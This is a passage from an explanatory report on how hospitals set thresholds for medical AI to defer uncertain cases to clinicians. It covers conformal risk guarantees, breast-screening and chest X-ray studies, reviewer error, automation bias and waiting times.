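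Alves and colleagues train the two models in DeCCaF separately because learned deferral methods such as Mozannar and Sontag's train the AI to concentrate on the cases it will keep. If several reviewers are then absent, the AI must decide cases it may handle poorly. DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%, but the tests used financial fraud alerts and nine simulated analysts. The design is plausible for a hospital with a changing rota, but it still needs a clinical test.

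### A statistical guarantee on average loss

The methods above rely on counts from past cases, which may look better than future ones by luck. *Conformal risk control* adds a margin for this. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, set out the procedure, which works as follows for triage:

1. Collect n calibration cases with reference answers. These must be separate from the cases used to train the AI.
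2. Define a loss for each case, with a maximum possible value B. For example, the loss is 1 if the AI would settle the case alone and get it wrong, and 0 otherwise, so B = 1.
3. Choose α, the highest average loss the hospital will accept.
4. Choose the least strict threshold t that satisfies

[n ÷ (n + 1)] × R(t) + B ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

R(t) is the average loss on the calibration cases. The second term provides the margin by assuming the next patient incurs the worst possible loss. With the 551 cases from Zhang and colleagues and α = 1%, the condition becomes (autonomous errors + 1) ÷ 552 ≤ 0.01, which allows up to four errors. A threshold of 0.90 left three, so it meets the condition. With α = 0.5%, only one error is allowed, so the hospital would need a stricter threshold.

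The guarantee holds for small samples and needs no assumption about how the AI works or how its scores are distributed. It does require that a stricter threshold never increases the loss on any case, and that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival was equally likely. In practice, new patients must resemble the calibration patients. A new scanner, a flu epidemic or a software update can break this assumption, and the formula does not detect when this happens.

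The guarantee also covers only an average, taken over the random choice of calibration cases as well as the new case (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues used the method to limit how much of a bowel polyp a program failed to mark on an image, with a target of 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87%, which met the target, but the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits would have been above 10%. A hospital normally calibrates only once, so its result could be one of those above the target.

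Limiting the loss over all patients is also weaker than limiting the error rate in the autonomous stream. If the AI settles only 10% of cases, a 1% limit over all patients would still allow it to be wrong in one in ten of those cases. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) notes that the standard method avoids the harder problem of controlling the rate among accepted cases. That rate can rise when the threshold gets stricter, which the standard method does not allow. Newer methods address this. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) treats the total risk over the cases a system settles and the risk per settled case as separate targets. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the guarantee to losses that can rise, provided the procedure for choosing the threshold is sufficiently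 stable.

In principle, the loss can include severity. But if a missed emergency is weighted the same as 1,000 human reviews, the maximum loss, B, is 1,000. To guarantee an average loss below 0.1 reviews per patient, a hospital would then need at least 9,999 calibration cases, even if the AI made no errors on them.

The audit by Li and colleagues shows how a guarantee that holds overall can fail for the patients who most need protection. They used conformal prediction, which lists every outcome it cannot exclude for a patient and should include the true outcome at least 90% of the time. The software cleared a patient if the list contained only "no event"; otherwise, a clinician reviewed the case. The data came from 123 people with lung cancer, 28 of whom died within two years.

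Before the correction for the lower death rate, one tested model sent every patient to review. Afterwards it sent only 42.5%, and its lists still contained the true outcome 91.0% of the time. Yet the software cleared 39.0% of the patients who died. Correct lists for survivors, who were the majority, kept the overall figure above 90%. At a death rate of 22.8%, the guarantee can hold even if the lists are wrong for up to 0.10 ÷ 0.228, or 44%, of the patients who die.

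When the researchers set a separate threshold for each outcome, the software cleared only 1.7% of the patients who died, but it sent 95.6% of all patients to review. With separate thresholds at the 90% level, the software cannot clear anyone until the calibration sample contains at least nine deaths, and the samples of 31 patients contained about seven on average. The researchers reused the same 123 patients in 200 random splits, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere, but the nine-death minimum applies to any data set at that level.

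### A detailed example from breast screening

Bernstein and colleagues propose choosing a threshold by comparing the AI-assisted workflow with radiologists' current performance. They use the 114,229 past mammograms described earlier, which the Mirai model scored for cancer risk. The AI clears every mammogram with a risk score at or below the threshold, so here a lower threshold is stricter.

Missed cancers can be counted in three ways. The gross count is the number of cancers among the mammograms the AI clears. The net count excludes those that radiologists had also missed in ordinary practice. The adjusted count subtracts from the net count the extra cancers that radiologists might find in the remaining mammograms, because they would have fewer to read and a larger share would show cancer.

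| | Threshold 0.20 | Threshold 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms cleared by the AI | 85,220 (75%) | 41,127 (36%) |
| Missed cancers, gross | 223 | 49 |
| Missed cancers, net | 141 | 30 |
| Missed cancers, adjusted | 121 | 0 |
| Women without cancer spared a recall | 5,803 | 2,444 |

The adjusted figures assume that radiologists would find 30% of the cancers they had previously missed among the mammograms they still read. At the threshold of 0.20, there were 66 such cancers, so the number of additional missed cancers falls from 141 to about 121 (141 − 0.30 × 66). At 0.05, there were 129, so the number falls from 30 to about −9 (30 − 0.30 × 129), which the researchers report as no additional missed cancers.

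The threshold of 0.20 has the highest value of Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Bernstein and colleagues call it mathematically optimal, but this choice includes a hidden judgement about harm because J gives equal weight to a percentage point of sensitivity and a percentage point of specificity. In these data, 1% of the women with cancer is about 9 people, and 1% of those without it is about 1,134. Maximising J therefore assumes that a missed cancer is as harmful as about 131 unnecessary readings.

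Raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.20 saves 44,093 readings and adds 111 missed cancers by the net count, or about 400 readings saved for each cancer missed. It also spares 3,359 more women an unnecessary recall. If each recall counts as five readings, the higher threshold is preferable only if a missed cancer counts as fewer than about 550 readings. Few screening programmes would be comfortable stating such a number, but it is easier to debate than a risk score of 0.20.

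The researchers' alternative is to choose the loosest threshold that adds no missed cancers after the adjustment. It avoids setting a price on cancer, but it depends heavily on how much radiologists improve. Their full table of thresholds gives these results:

| Previously missed cancers that radiologists now find | Loosest threshold with no net increase | Readings saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03 | 21% |
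| 30% | 0.05 | 36% |
| 50% | 0.07 | 46% |
| 70% | 0.09 | 53% |

If radiologists do not improve at all, even a threshold of 0.02, which saves only 10% of readings, adds two missed cancers. No radiologist in the study worked with the AI, and Bernstein and colleagues state that the percentages are hypothetical. They recommend a study in which radiologists read the same images with and without the AI at different thresholds.

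An adjusted count of zero also offsets losses for some women against gains for others. At a threshold of 0.05, 30 women whose cancers radiologists had found would no longer be diagnosed, while about 39 others would gain a diagnosis. More women would be diagnosed overall, but a programme would still have to explain the missed diagnoses to those 30 women. The analysis comes from one site, counts all cancers equally and does not separate women by age or breast density.

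### One threshold or several for different patients

A threshold that works on average can be wrong for some patients, sometimes because of the equipment used. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, published in 2026, applied one threshold to images from several makes of machine. The AI flagged 23.5% of examinations on Siemens machines and 5.0% on Philips machines. It did not flag 16 of the 115 cancers that ordinary screening had found, and 12 of those 16 were on Philips images. The drop in cancer detection on Philips machines was not statistically significant, but the difference in flagging is large enough to justify a separate threshold for each make.

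Differences between groups of patients are harder to correct. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) used five image and text datasets to test classifiers that decline uncertain cases. In every dataset, average accuracy rose as the classifier declined more cases. The group with the lowest accuracy gained less than the others, and in one dataset of face photographs, its accuracy fell.

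One of their examples used chest X-rays to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, whose disease may still be undiagnosed. The model can be confident when it is wrong about these patients, so a stricter threshold can raise their error rate, as with the badly ranked signal described earlier.

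Jones and colleagues also compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that made the same numbers of right and wrong decisions but distributed them without regard to group. The real classifiers did considerably worse than the hypothetical ones for the group with the lowest accuracy. The best remedy they found was to train the model for similar accuracy in all groups before adding deferral, which required training data that recorded each person's group. A stricter threshold then helped every group.

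The agent that Zhang and colleagues tested was less accurate in older patients, so age may be a similar problem. Accuracy differed less between the sexes. Older patients are often at higher clinical risk, so an unreviewed error may also do them more harm. The researchers call for dedicated bias checks before drawing firm conclusions.

Invented figures for two groups of 500 patients show what a separate threshold would change:

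| | Settled by the AI | Autonomous errors | Sent to a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger patients, common threshold | 300 | 3 (1%) | 200 |
| Older patients, common threshold | 250 | 10 (4%) | 250 |
| Older patients, stricter threshold | 100 | 1 (1%) | 400 |

The stricter threshold removes nine errors for 150 extra reviews, or about 17 reviews per error, which is easily worthwhile if one error counts as much as 100 reviews. It also makes the error rates equal for older and younger patients, but widens the gap in waiting. Four in five older patients now wait for a clinician, compared with two in five younger ones. The hospital could not equalise both error rates and waiting by moving thresholds, because the AI is less reliable for older patients.

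The cost rule helps decide between these options. If the chances of error are calibrated within each group and an error does the same harm in both, the same limit on p is right for everyone, even if it defers older patients more often. If a score of 0.90 means a 1% chance of error in one group and 4% in another, a common score threshold holds the groups to different standards of safety, and separate thresholds correct this. A stricter limit for frail patients is also justified if errors harm them more. Setting separate thresholds reliably requires enough test cases from each group. A threshold based on race or sex also needs a stronger justification than one based on the make of a scanner. When a group is too small for its own threshold, sending all its cases to a clinician is safer than using a threshold set for patients on whom the AI works better, as long as the hospital has enough reviewers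 to review the cases promptly.

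## What reviewers do with the deferred cases

Once reviewers can make mistakes too, the number of wrong decisions in the whole workflow is

total errors = A + m × E + w × C

A is the number of cases the AI gets wrong without deferring them, E is the number of deferred cases it gets wrong, and C is the number of deferred cases it gets right. The reviewer fails to correct a share m of the E cases and gets a share w of the C cases wrong.

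At a threshold of 0.90, the main simulation by Zhang and colleagues gives A = 3, E = 49 and C = 230. No clinician took part in the simulation, so the values of m and w here are assumptions. Suppose reviewers miss 20% of the AI's errors and err on 2% of the cases the AI had right:

3 + 0.20 × 49 + 0.02 × 230 = 3 + 9.8 + 4.6 = 17.4

About 17 patients would get a wrong diagnosis, and only 3 of them would be in the autonomous stream. The same reviewer would do slightly worse without the AI's help:

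| Workflow | Autonomous errors | AI errors the reviewer misses | New errors by the reviewer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI settles every case | 52 | 0 | 0 | 52 |
| Threshold of 0.90 | 3 | 9.8 | 4.6 | 17.4 |
| Reviewer decides every case | 0 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 20.4 |

If the last 272 cases went to the reviewer, the reviewer would miss 0.6 of the AI's 3 errors on average and make about 5.4 new errors in the 269 cases the AI got right. A stricter threshold can therefore raise the total number of errors.

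### When the AI should keep a case

Mozannar and Sontag's rule for single cases also works for groups: the AI should keep a group only if it errs less often than the reviewer would. If e is the AI's error rate in the group, the condition is

e < m × e + w × (1 − e), which is the same as e ÷ (1 − e) < w ÷ (1 − m)

With the assumed rates, the limit is an error rate of about 2.4%, and the autonomous stream is below it at 1.1%. However, the confidence interval for the stream's rate extends to 3.2%, which is above the limit. A reviewer who erred on fewer than 0.9% of the cases the AI had right would also make fewer errors than the AI even in this stream, and few hospitals are likely to know that rate, w, so precisely.

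When a hospital considers a stricter threshold, it should apply the condition to the newly deferred cases. The earlier counts from Bao and colleagues, for a move from 0.90 to 0.95, show how the answer can differ between models under the same assumed rates:

| Language model | Newly deferred cases | AI errors among them | Expected reviewer errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95 | 7 | 3.2 |
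| GLM-5 | 90 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 116 | 2 | 2.7 |

The stricter threshold prevents about four errors with GPT-OSS-120B. With the other two models, clinicians would do 90 or 116 extra reviews and the total number of errors would probably not fall, though two errors are too few to be sure.

The cost rule from the previous section changes in the same way. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a study of environmental AI, adds the expected harm from reviewer errors to the cost of a review. If q is the reviewer's chance of error, the AI should settle the case when p × H < c + q × H. Suppose an error costs as much as 100 reviews, the AI has a 3% chance of being wrong, and the reviewer has a 2.5% chance. A review would then prevent expected harm equal to only half its cost, so it is not worth doing.

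A hospital that wants a statistical guarantee should ask for one that covers both streams. *ConfTriage* (2026), which describes a system for judging whether lung nodules are malignant, proves that, with high probability, the combined error rate in future patients is no more than the combined rate in the test set plus a margin for chance. With 551 cases and 95% confidence, the usual margin (Hoeffding's) is about 5 percentage points. That is larger than the 3.2% error rate in the example, so a useful guarantee would need a much larger test set.

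### How often reviewers are right

The assumed rates describe a very good reviewer, who would be right in 96% of the 551 cases. Bao and colleagues cite an earlier study in which four board-certified physicians correctly diagnosed only 77.6% of 290 admissions from the same benchmark. If reviewers were only that accurate on the 279 deferred cases, they would get about 62 wrong, compared with the AI's 49, and deferral would do more harm than good. This is probably too pessimistic for a real hospital, where a physician can examine the patient again or ask a colleague, and where the recorded diagnosis is not the only acceptable answer. But it is a reason to measure reviewers' accuracy before assuming that they will correct the AI's errors.

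Reviewers may also do worst on the cases the AI gets wrong. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) scores a workflow as if every escalated message received the right label, and calls the result an upper bound because the escalated messages are unusually ambiguous. Bao and colleagues offer some evidence that people and AI make mistakes on the same cases. They asked three intensive-care clinicians to predict which of 72 patients would die within 90 days. Their agent was wrong about 33 patients, a number they had deliberately made high, and at least two of the three clinicians were also wrong about 20 of those 33. Predicting death is harder than diagnosing appendicitis, so this result does not give a value for m.

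After making their own predictions, the clinicians saw the agent's and judged them at least defensible in 84% of reviews. A defensible prediction can still turn out wrong, and a reviewer who asks only whether the AI's answer is defensible, not whether it is the best one, may approve many errors.

In ordinary care, other work makes it harder for reviewers to catch the AI's errors. A commentary published by BMJ (2026) argues that clinician oversight depends on the fragile assumption that people already short of time and attention can care for patients and also reliably catch a complex AI system's mistakes. Chen and colleagues cite a deployment in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations (58%) reached the final clinical notes. If reviewers missed 58% of the 49 deferred errors, the total number of uncaught errors in the example would be about 36 instead of 17.

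### An experiment on clinicians' response to deferral

Most simulations assume that a clinician who receives a deferred case decides exactly as if there were no AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. The clinicians chose treatments for written cases of acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath with three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A patient could have any combination of the three, or none.

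The researchers built 45 cases from real patients at one academic hospital. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to establish the reference diagnoses. For each case, clinicians read the history, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, judged how likely each of the three conditions was, and chose whether to give the standard treatments (antibiotics, diuretics or steroids).

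Each clinician worked through nine cases in an online survey, the first three without AI. The researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to one of two versions for the remaining six:

- 125 clinicians saw all of the AI's predictions, one score from 0 to 100 for each condition.
- 134 clinicians saw some of these scores, while the message "the model defers to you" replaced the others. Before starting, they had to confirm that a deferral meant the AI might or might not believe the patient had the condition.

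Three of the six cases included at least one prediction that the researchers had marked for withholding. They marked 28 of the 135 predictions by comparing the AI's predictions with the true diagnoses, which no working system could do. About nine in ten of the marked predictions were wrong. Because this selection was nearly perfect, the researchers could study how clinicians reacted separately from the quality of the routing signal.

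The results below concern only the conditions for which the researchers had marked the prediction:

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Notice of deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong predictions clearly made clinicians' decisions worse. Withholding them recovered part of the lost accuracy, and the remaining gap between clinicians who received a deferral (55%) and those without AI (62%) was not statistically significant. Clinicians who received a deferral gave no more unneeded treatments than those without AI, but they missed needed treatments significantly more often (42% versus 31%), as often as clinicians who had seen the wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in acute respiratory failure, a missed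 treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one.

The study offers two explanations but did not test either. Clinicians may have read "defers" as "does not find this condition", despite having confirmed the opposite. Or the scores still on the screen may have brought those conditions to mind more easily, making the withheld condition seem less likely (availability bias). Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder under deferral, with an average of 1.27 on a four-point scale compared with 1.17 without AI.

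The rate of missed treatments was higher under deferral than without AI, by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had. This suggests training might help, but the researchers did not test the difference for significance, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

The experiment has other limits. Clinicians working through vignettes for a gift card may concentrate less, or feel less pressure, than they would at a bedside. They always saw the cases without AI first, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the difference between those cases and the ones with AI. Only the comparison between the two AI versions was randomised, and the rates of missed treatments were almost identical for both versions.

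The most important limit on applying this result to triage is that the AI withheld only some of its predictions for a patient. When an agent like the one tested by Zhang and colleagues defers, the whole case goes to a clinician, and no other scores need to be shown. There would then be little to cause the availability bias that Jabbour and colleagues describe. In an earlier study of wildlife images that they cite, the AI's answer was either shown in full or hidden, and deferral reduced the harm from wrong answers. A clinician could still misread a whole-case deferral, for example as a sign that the AI had found nothing urgent. The deferral notice should be worded to rule that out, and the hospital should test the wording on its own staff.

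### What to show the reviewer

A hospital can send reviewers a deferred case without the AI's answer, with the answer, or with the answer and reasons for and against it. Showing the answer could keep reviewers from making new errors on cases the AI got right, which were 82% of the deferred cases in the main simulation. It could also lead reviewers to repeat the AI's mistakes. In the worked example, reviewers make 4.6 new errors. Even if showing the AI's answer prevented all of them, total errors would rise if reviewers also missed an extra 10% of the AI's 49 errors, which is 4.9.

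Automation bias can be far larger than that. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
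|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The AI was imaginary and wrong more often than most products would be, so these percentages do not apply directly to practice. But deferral creates a similar situation. In the main simulation, the AI was wrong in 9.4% of all cases and in 17.6% of the deferred ones. A reviewer whose trust in the AI is based on its overall record will trust it too much on the cases it defers.

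Explaining an AI's answer does not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. AI advice may also discourage people from admitting doubt. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), an experiment with 863 people outside medicine, advice lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points when nothing was at stake and by about 11 when something was. A reviewer might similarly accept the AI's answer instead of ordering another test.

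Some professionals have the opposite problem and ignore good advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, cite a field study in which radiologists in two of three departments stopped using an AI because reconciling its answers with their own views was too tiring. The paper's own experiment, on personal finance, found that when an AI gave no advice on some decisions, people who considered themselves experts were more willing to accept its advice on the rest, while people who felt less expert tended to accept less. The AI withheld advice at random and the advice it gave was always sound, so advice quality cannot explain the difference. If the same holds in medicine, showing the AI's answer in only some deferred cases could affect senior and junior reviewers differently.

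Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, tested the fullest option, which they call guided deferral. Their language model uses written reports of spinal MRI scans to predict whether the spine is narrowed at particular places. When a prediction is uncertain, the model passes the question to a person, along with its estimated probability, the main reason for and the main reason against narrowing.

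In a pilot study, 20 researchers with biomedical training, none of them spine specialists, answered the 30 questions on which the model was least certain. Each participant first answered without help. If the answer matched the model's, the participant moved on. Otherwise, the participant saw the guidance and could keep or change the answer.

Every participant's accuracy improved with guidance, and on average the guided participants did better than either the unguided participants or the model alone. Whether they changed their answer depended on whether the model was right, so they were not simply giving in to it. These results are encouraging, but the study had no group that took a second look without guidance and none that saw the model's answer without the reasons, so it cannot show that the reasons helped. This design also cannot correct an error that the person and the model share, because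 the review ends when they agree.

Asking reviewers for their own answer before showing them the AI's still seems the most sensible starting point. It keeps their first judgement independent and lets the hospital record how often they change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's. It takes more time than approving an answer on the screen, and it is unlikely to help if reviewers learn to enter a careless first answer and wait for the AI's guidance.

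If the AI continues to manage the patient after the review, the reviewer must also check its later decisions. Chen and colleagues tested two kinds of feedback on 150 physician-rated errors. Telling the AI only to reconsider fixed 24.8% of the errors, while a full correction, which stated the problem, the right action and the reason, fixed 73.6%. But new potentially unsafe decisions followed 30.2% of the full corrections, compared with 19.7% of the instructions to reconsider. One good correction therefore does not make it safe to return the patient to the autonomous stream.

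### Waiting as harm

The error formula counts a correct diagnosis as a success even if it arrives too late. A simple queue shows how quickly delay can grow. Suppose 16 patients arrive per hour at random times, and one clinician reviews the deferred cases, taking five minutes on average, or 12 cases per hour. If λ cases join the queue per hour and the clinician can review μ per hour, the average wait in hours before a review begins is

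wait = (λ ÷ μ) ÷ (μ − λ)

This standard formula assumes that review times vary widely around their average. In the table below, one patient in 20 is urgent, and the AI defers every urgent patient. In the last two columns, the clinician finishes any review already under way and then takes urgent cases first.

| Share deferred | Wait in order of arrival | Urgent first: urgent patients | Urgent first: other patients |
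|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 min | 4 min | 11 min |
| 60% | 20 min | 4 min | 21 min |
| 70% | 70 min | 5 min | 75 min |

Raising the share of cases deferred from 50% to 60% adds ten minutes to the average wait, and raising it from 60% to 70% adds another fifty, bringing the wait to 70 minutes. At 75%, cases arrive as fast as the clinician can review them, and the queue grows without limit. A hospital that makes its threshold stricter to protect patients could therefore leave an urgent patient waiting more than an hour for a decision that the AI might have got right immediately. With a second reviewer, the 70-minute wait would fall to less than two minutes.

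Putting urgent patients first nearly removes their delay and adds little to other patients' waits, but it works only for patients recognised as urgent. At 70% deferral, an urgent patient who is missed and left in the ordinary queue waits about 75 minutes, slightly longer than if nobody had sorted the queue. If the AI does the sorting, it is ranking the cases it had low confidence in. Red flags and vital signs recorded on arrival are a useful second source of information about urgency.

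Sorting for one disease can also delay patients with another. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) simulates radiology departments with several triage products and several diseases. How much time patients gain or lose depends on how common each disease is, how long a reading takes, how busy the department is and how accurate the products are. *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023) also accounts for the number of radiologists on site and emergencies that override the AI's ranking. Both papers model software that reorders a queue without removing cases, but a hospital can use the same method with its own arrival rates before setting a deferral threshold.

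### Harder cases and lost practice

Deferral changes the mix of cases clinicians see. In the opening table of 1,000 hypothetical patients, 5% had the disease, compared with 19% of those sent to a clinician. The deferred cases are also harder, at least for the AI.

Harder cases probably take longer to review, and a small increase in review time can make the wait much longer. At 60% deferral, if the average review takes six minutes instead of five, the average wait rises from 20 minutes to almost two and a half hours. A hospital should therefore time its reviewers on deferred cases, not on its ordinary mix of cases.

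The change's effect on accuracy is mostly conjecture. Reviewers might find more disease, as Bernstein and colleagues assume for mammograms. They might equally tire sooner when every case is difficult, or start to see disease where there is none. Rushing to shorten the queue could raise both m and w. None of the experiments above gave clinicians only deferred cases for weeks or months, so they cannot show which effect is stronger.

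*Augmentation or erosion?* cites more direct evidence that working with AI can weaken skills. In a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, the rate at which doctors found precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI had become part of their routine. The study was observational, so other changes over the same period may explain some of the fall. The setting also differs from deferral, because the AI assisted during the examination and did not take easy cases away from the doctors.

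The idea that clinicians lose skill when they stop seeing easy cases is therefore plausible but still a guess. Radiologists learn what disease looks like partly by seeing many normal scans, and trainees usually start with simple cases. A hospital could keep reviewers in practice by mixing some cases the AI was confident about into their queue. In the example with 60% deferral, adding one such case per hour would lengthen the average wait from 20 minutes to about 38, so the hospital would need to find extra reviewing time first.

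## Results from breast screening, chest X-rays, patient messages and remote monitoring

Most of the evidence on deferral comes from simulations. Researchers take cases that clinicians have already decided, add an AI's answers and scores, and calculate what would have happened if the AI had settled some of the cases alone. No patient misses a review because of such a study. But, as in the CoDoC analysis described earlier, the researchers assume that clinicians would have read the deferred cases as they did originally, and they count a missed disease only if someone eventually found it.

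### Mammograms that no radiologist would read

A 2022 simulation on German mammograms tested the breast-screening design that warns radiologists about missed lesions. The AI alone was less accurate than the average radiologist, but the combination of the two did better than radiologists because the AI decided only the exams where its confidence was high. At two outside screening sites, it correctly cleared 63% of exams as normal. The simulation compared the combination with a single radiologist's reading, before the conference at which readers agree on a decision, so it did not test the combination against the full screening process.

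*AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports a later Dutch simulation that did use double reading as its comparator. Sarah Verboom and her colleagues used 41,469 exams of 15,522 women from the Dutch screening programme in Utrecht. Their AI gave each exam a probability of cancer and a separate estimate of that probability's uncertainty. The best estimate of uncertainty was the entropy of the average score for the most suspicious region. Entropy is low when that score is near either end of the scale and high when it is near the middle. When uncertainty was low, the strategy cleared women with a low probability of cancer and recalled those with a high probability for more tests. Two radiologists read the remaining exams. The researchers set the thresholds on half of the women and measured the results on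 the other half.

The AI decided 38% of exams alone. The workflow found 6.6 cancers and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000 exams, compared with 6.7 and 23.9 for two radiologists. The release shows one cancer that radiologists had found and the AI would have missed with a confident reading. It was an early cancer confined to the milk ducts in a 52-year-old woman, and the first of her two radiologists had also read the breast as normal.

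The loss may be slightly larger than one cancer. On the exams the AI classified with high confidence, its sensitivity was 85.4%, compared with 88.9% for two radiologists. Those exams included roughly 77 cancers, so the AI missed two or three more than the radiologists did.

Cancer was about as common among the exams the AI settled (9.8 per 1,000) as among those it deferred (8.6 per 1,000), because the AI was sure about many obvious tumours as well as many normal exams. As a result, about 19% of the women recalled would have been recalled without a radiologist looking at their images. Verboom notes that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and suggests that radiologists could check the AI's recalls as well as its uncertain exams. The AI would then decide alone only when it was confident that an exam was negative.

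Verboom told Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, that radiologists also made more mistakes on the exams the AI was unsure of. This supports the earlier concern about reviewers' accuracy on deferred cases. (The article prints the rates per 1,000 as percentages, so its recall rate of 23.6% is ten times too high.)

### Mammograms that at least one radiologist reads

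Two other breast-screening studies report similar savings in workload, but neither has an autonomous stream. In the GEMINI study, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, followed 10,889 women who attended routine screening in and around Aberdeen in 2023. Two people read each mammogram without seeing the AI's opinion, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers then calculated what would have happened if the AI had replaced the second reader in some cases:

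- If the AI replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first, human readings would fall by 44%, and the programme would miss one cancer that routine reading had found.
- If it did so only when both saw no reason to recall the woman, readings would fall by 37%, with no such cancer missed.

The first reader still looks at every exam, so coverage is zero. A saving of 44% is close to the maximum for this design, which removes at most one of two readers and some of the third reader's work.

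"Missed" here means missed relative to routine reading, which also misses some cancers. In another part of the study, which did affect patients, senior readers took a second look when the AI flagged a woman for recall and the human readers did not. They reviewed 1,345 exams, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers in addition to the 106 that routine reading had found. They did about 122 reviews for each additional cancer, but 63% of the reviews took 30 seconds or less. Combining these reviews with the second design above would find 10.4% more cancers than routine reading. The combination would save 31% of readings if one senior reader did each extra review and 19% if three did.

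Of the 17,421 women who attended, the images of 4,992 never reached the AI because a software fault ended sessions after 30 minutes. The AI also rejected 1,260 exams that fell outside its permitted use. The fault can be repaired, but a programme would still need two human readers for the rejected exams.

The manufacturer recommended recalibrating the software before the study, but the team lacked the time and approvals, so it kept thresholds set on older images from the same site. The AI then flagged 14.6% of women for recall, compared with 13.0% in the older data. De Vries and colleagues suggest that natural variation or a software update on the mammography machines may explain the difference.

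GEMINI does not yet have figures for interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening. They are the best evidence of what a screening programme missed. MASAI, a Swedish trial, measured them, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results. In the AI group, the AI scored each exam from 1 to 10. One radiologist read exams scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*). In the control group, two radiologists read every exam without AI.

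The trial randomised 105,934 women. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 women compared with 93. This met the trial's aim of showing that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse than double reading. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the 12% reduction was not statistically significant, and that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, with 44% less reading.

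MASAI is much stronger evidence than the simulations because radiologists worked with the AI and the researchers followed up to see who developed cancer. It shows that one radiologist with AI can replace two on most exams, but it did not test what happens when nobody reads an exam.

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to answering that question. It compared several ways of reading the same women's mammograms. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as standard reading (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04), which met the trial's criterion for being no worse. In this comparison, the AI judged every exam, with no deferral to human review.

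### Chest X-rays and the mix of patients

For chest X-rays, the share that AI could settle alone varies enormously. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reviews 11 studies in which AI separated normal X-rays from abnormal ones, and gives a range of 15.0% to 99.8%. Most of the variation comes from how many patients had something wrong:

coverage = specificity × (1 − prevalence) + (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence

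If 85% of X-rays are abnormal, even a perfect AI can clear only 15%. The table uses the review's counts for six of its data sets. The reviewers calculated most of these counts from published rates.

| Setting | Abnormal | Cleared by AI | Abnormal X-rays missed | Abnormal among those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General population, India | 0.3% | 99.8% | 1,011 of 3,033 (33%) | 1 in 1,000 |
| Visa applicants, United Arab Emirates | 1.5% | 71.5% | 749 of 19,632 (3.8%) | 1 in 1,250 |
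| Health checks, South Korea | 11% | 42.9% | 18 of 650 (2.8%) | 1 in 140 |
| Preventive checks, Moscow | 45% | 54.8% | 290 of 260,348 (0.1%) | 1 in 1,090 |
| General hospital, Singapore | 61% | 28.6% | 299 of 12,711 (2.4%) | 1 in 20 |
| Several hospitals, United Kingdom | 85% | 15.0% | 13 of 3,307 (0.4%) | 1 in 45 |

The Indian AI missed a third of all abnormal X-rays, but the group it cleared looks safe because disease was rare, as with the mammograms described earlier. In Singapore, the AI missed only 2.4% of abnormal X-rays, but 1 in 20 of the X-rays it cleared was abnormal.

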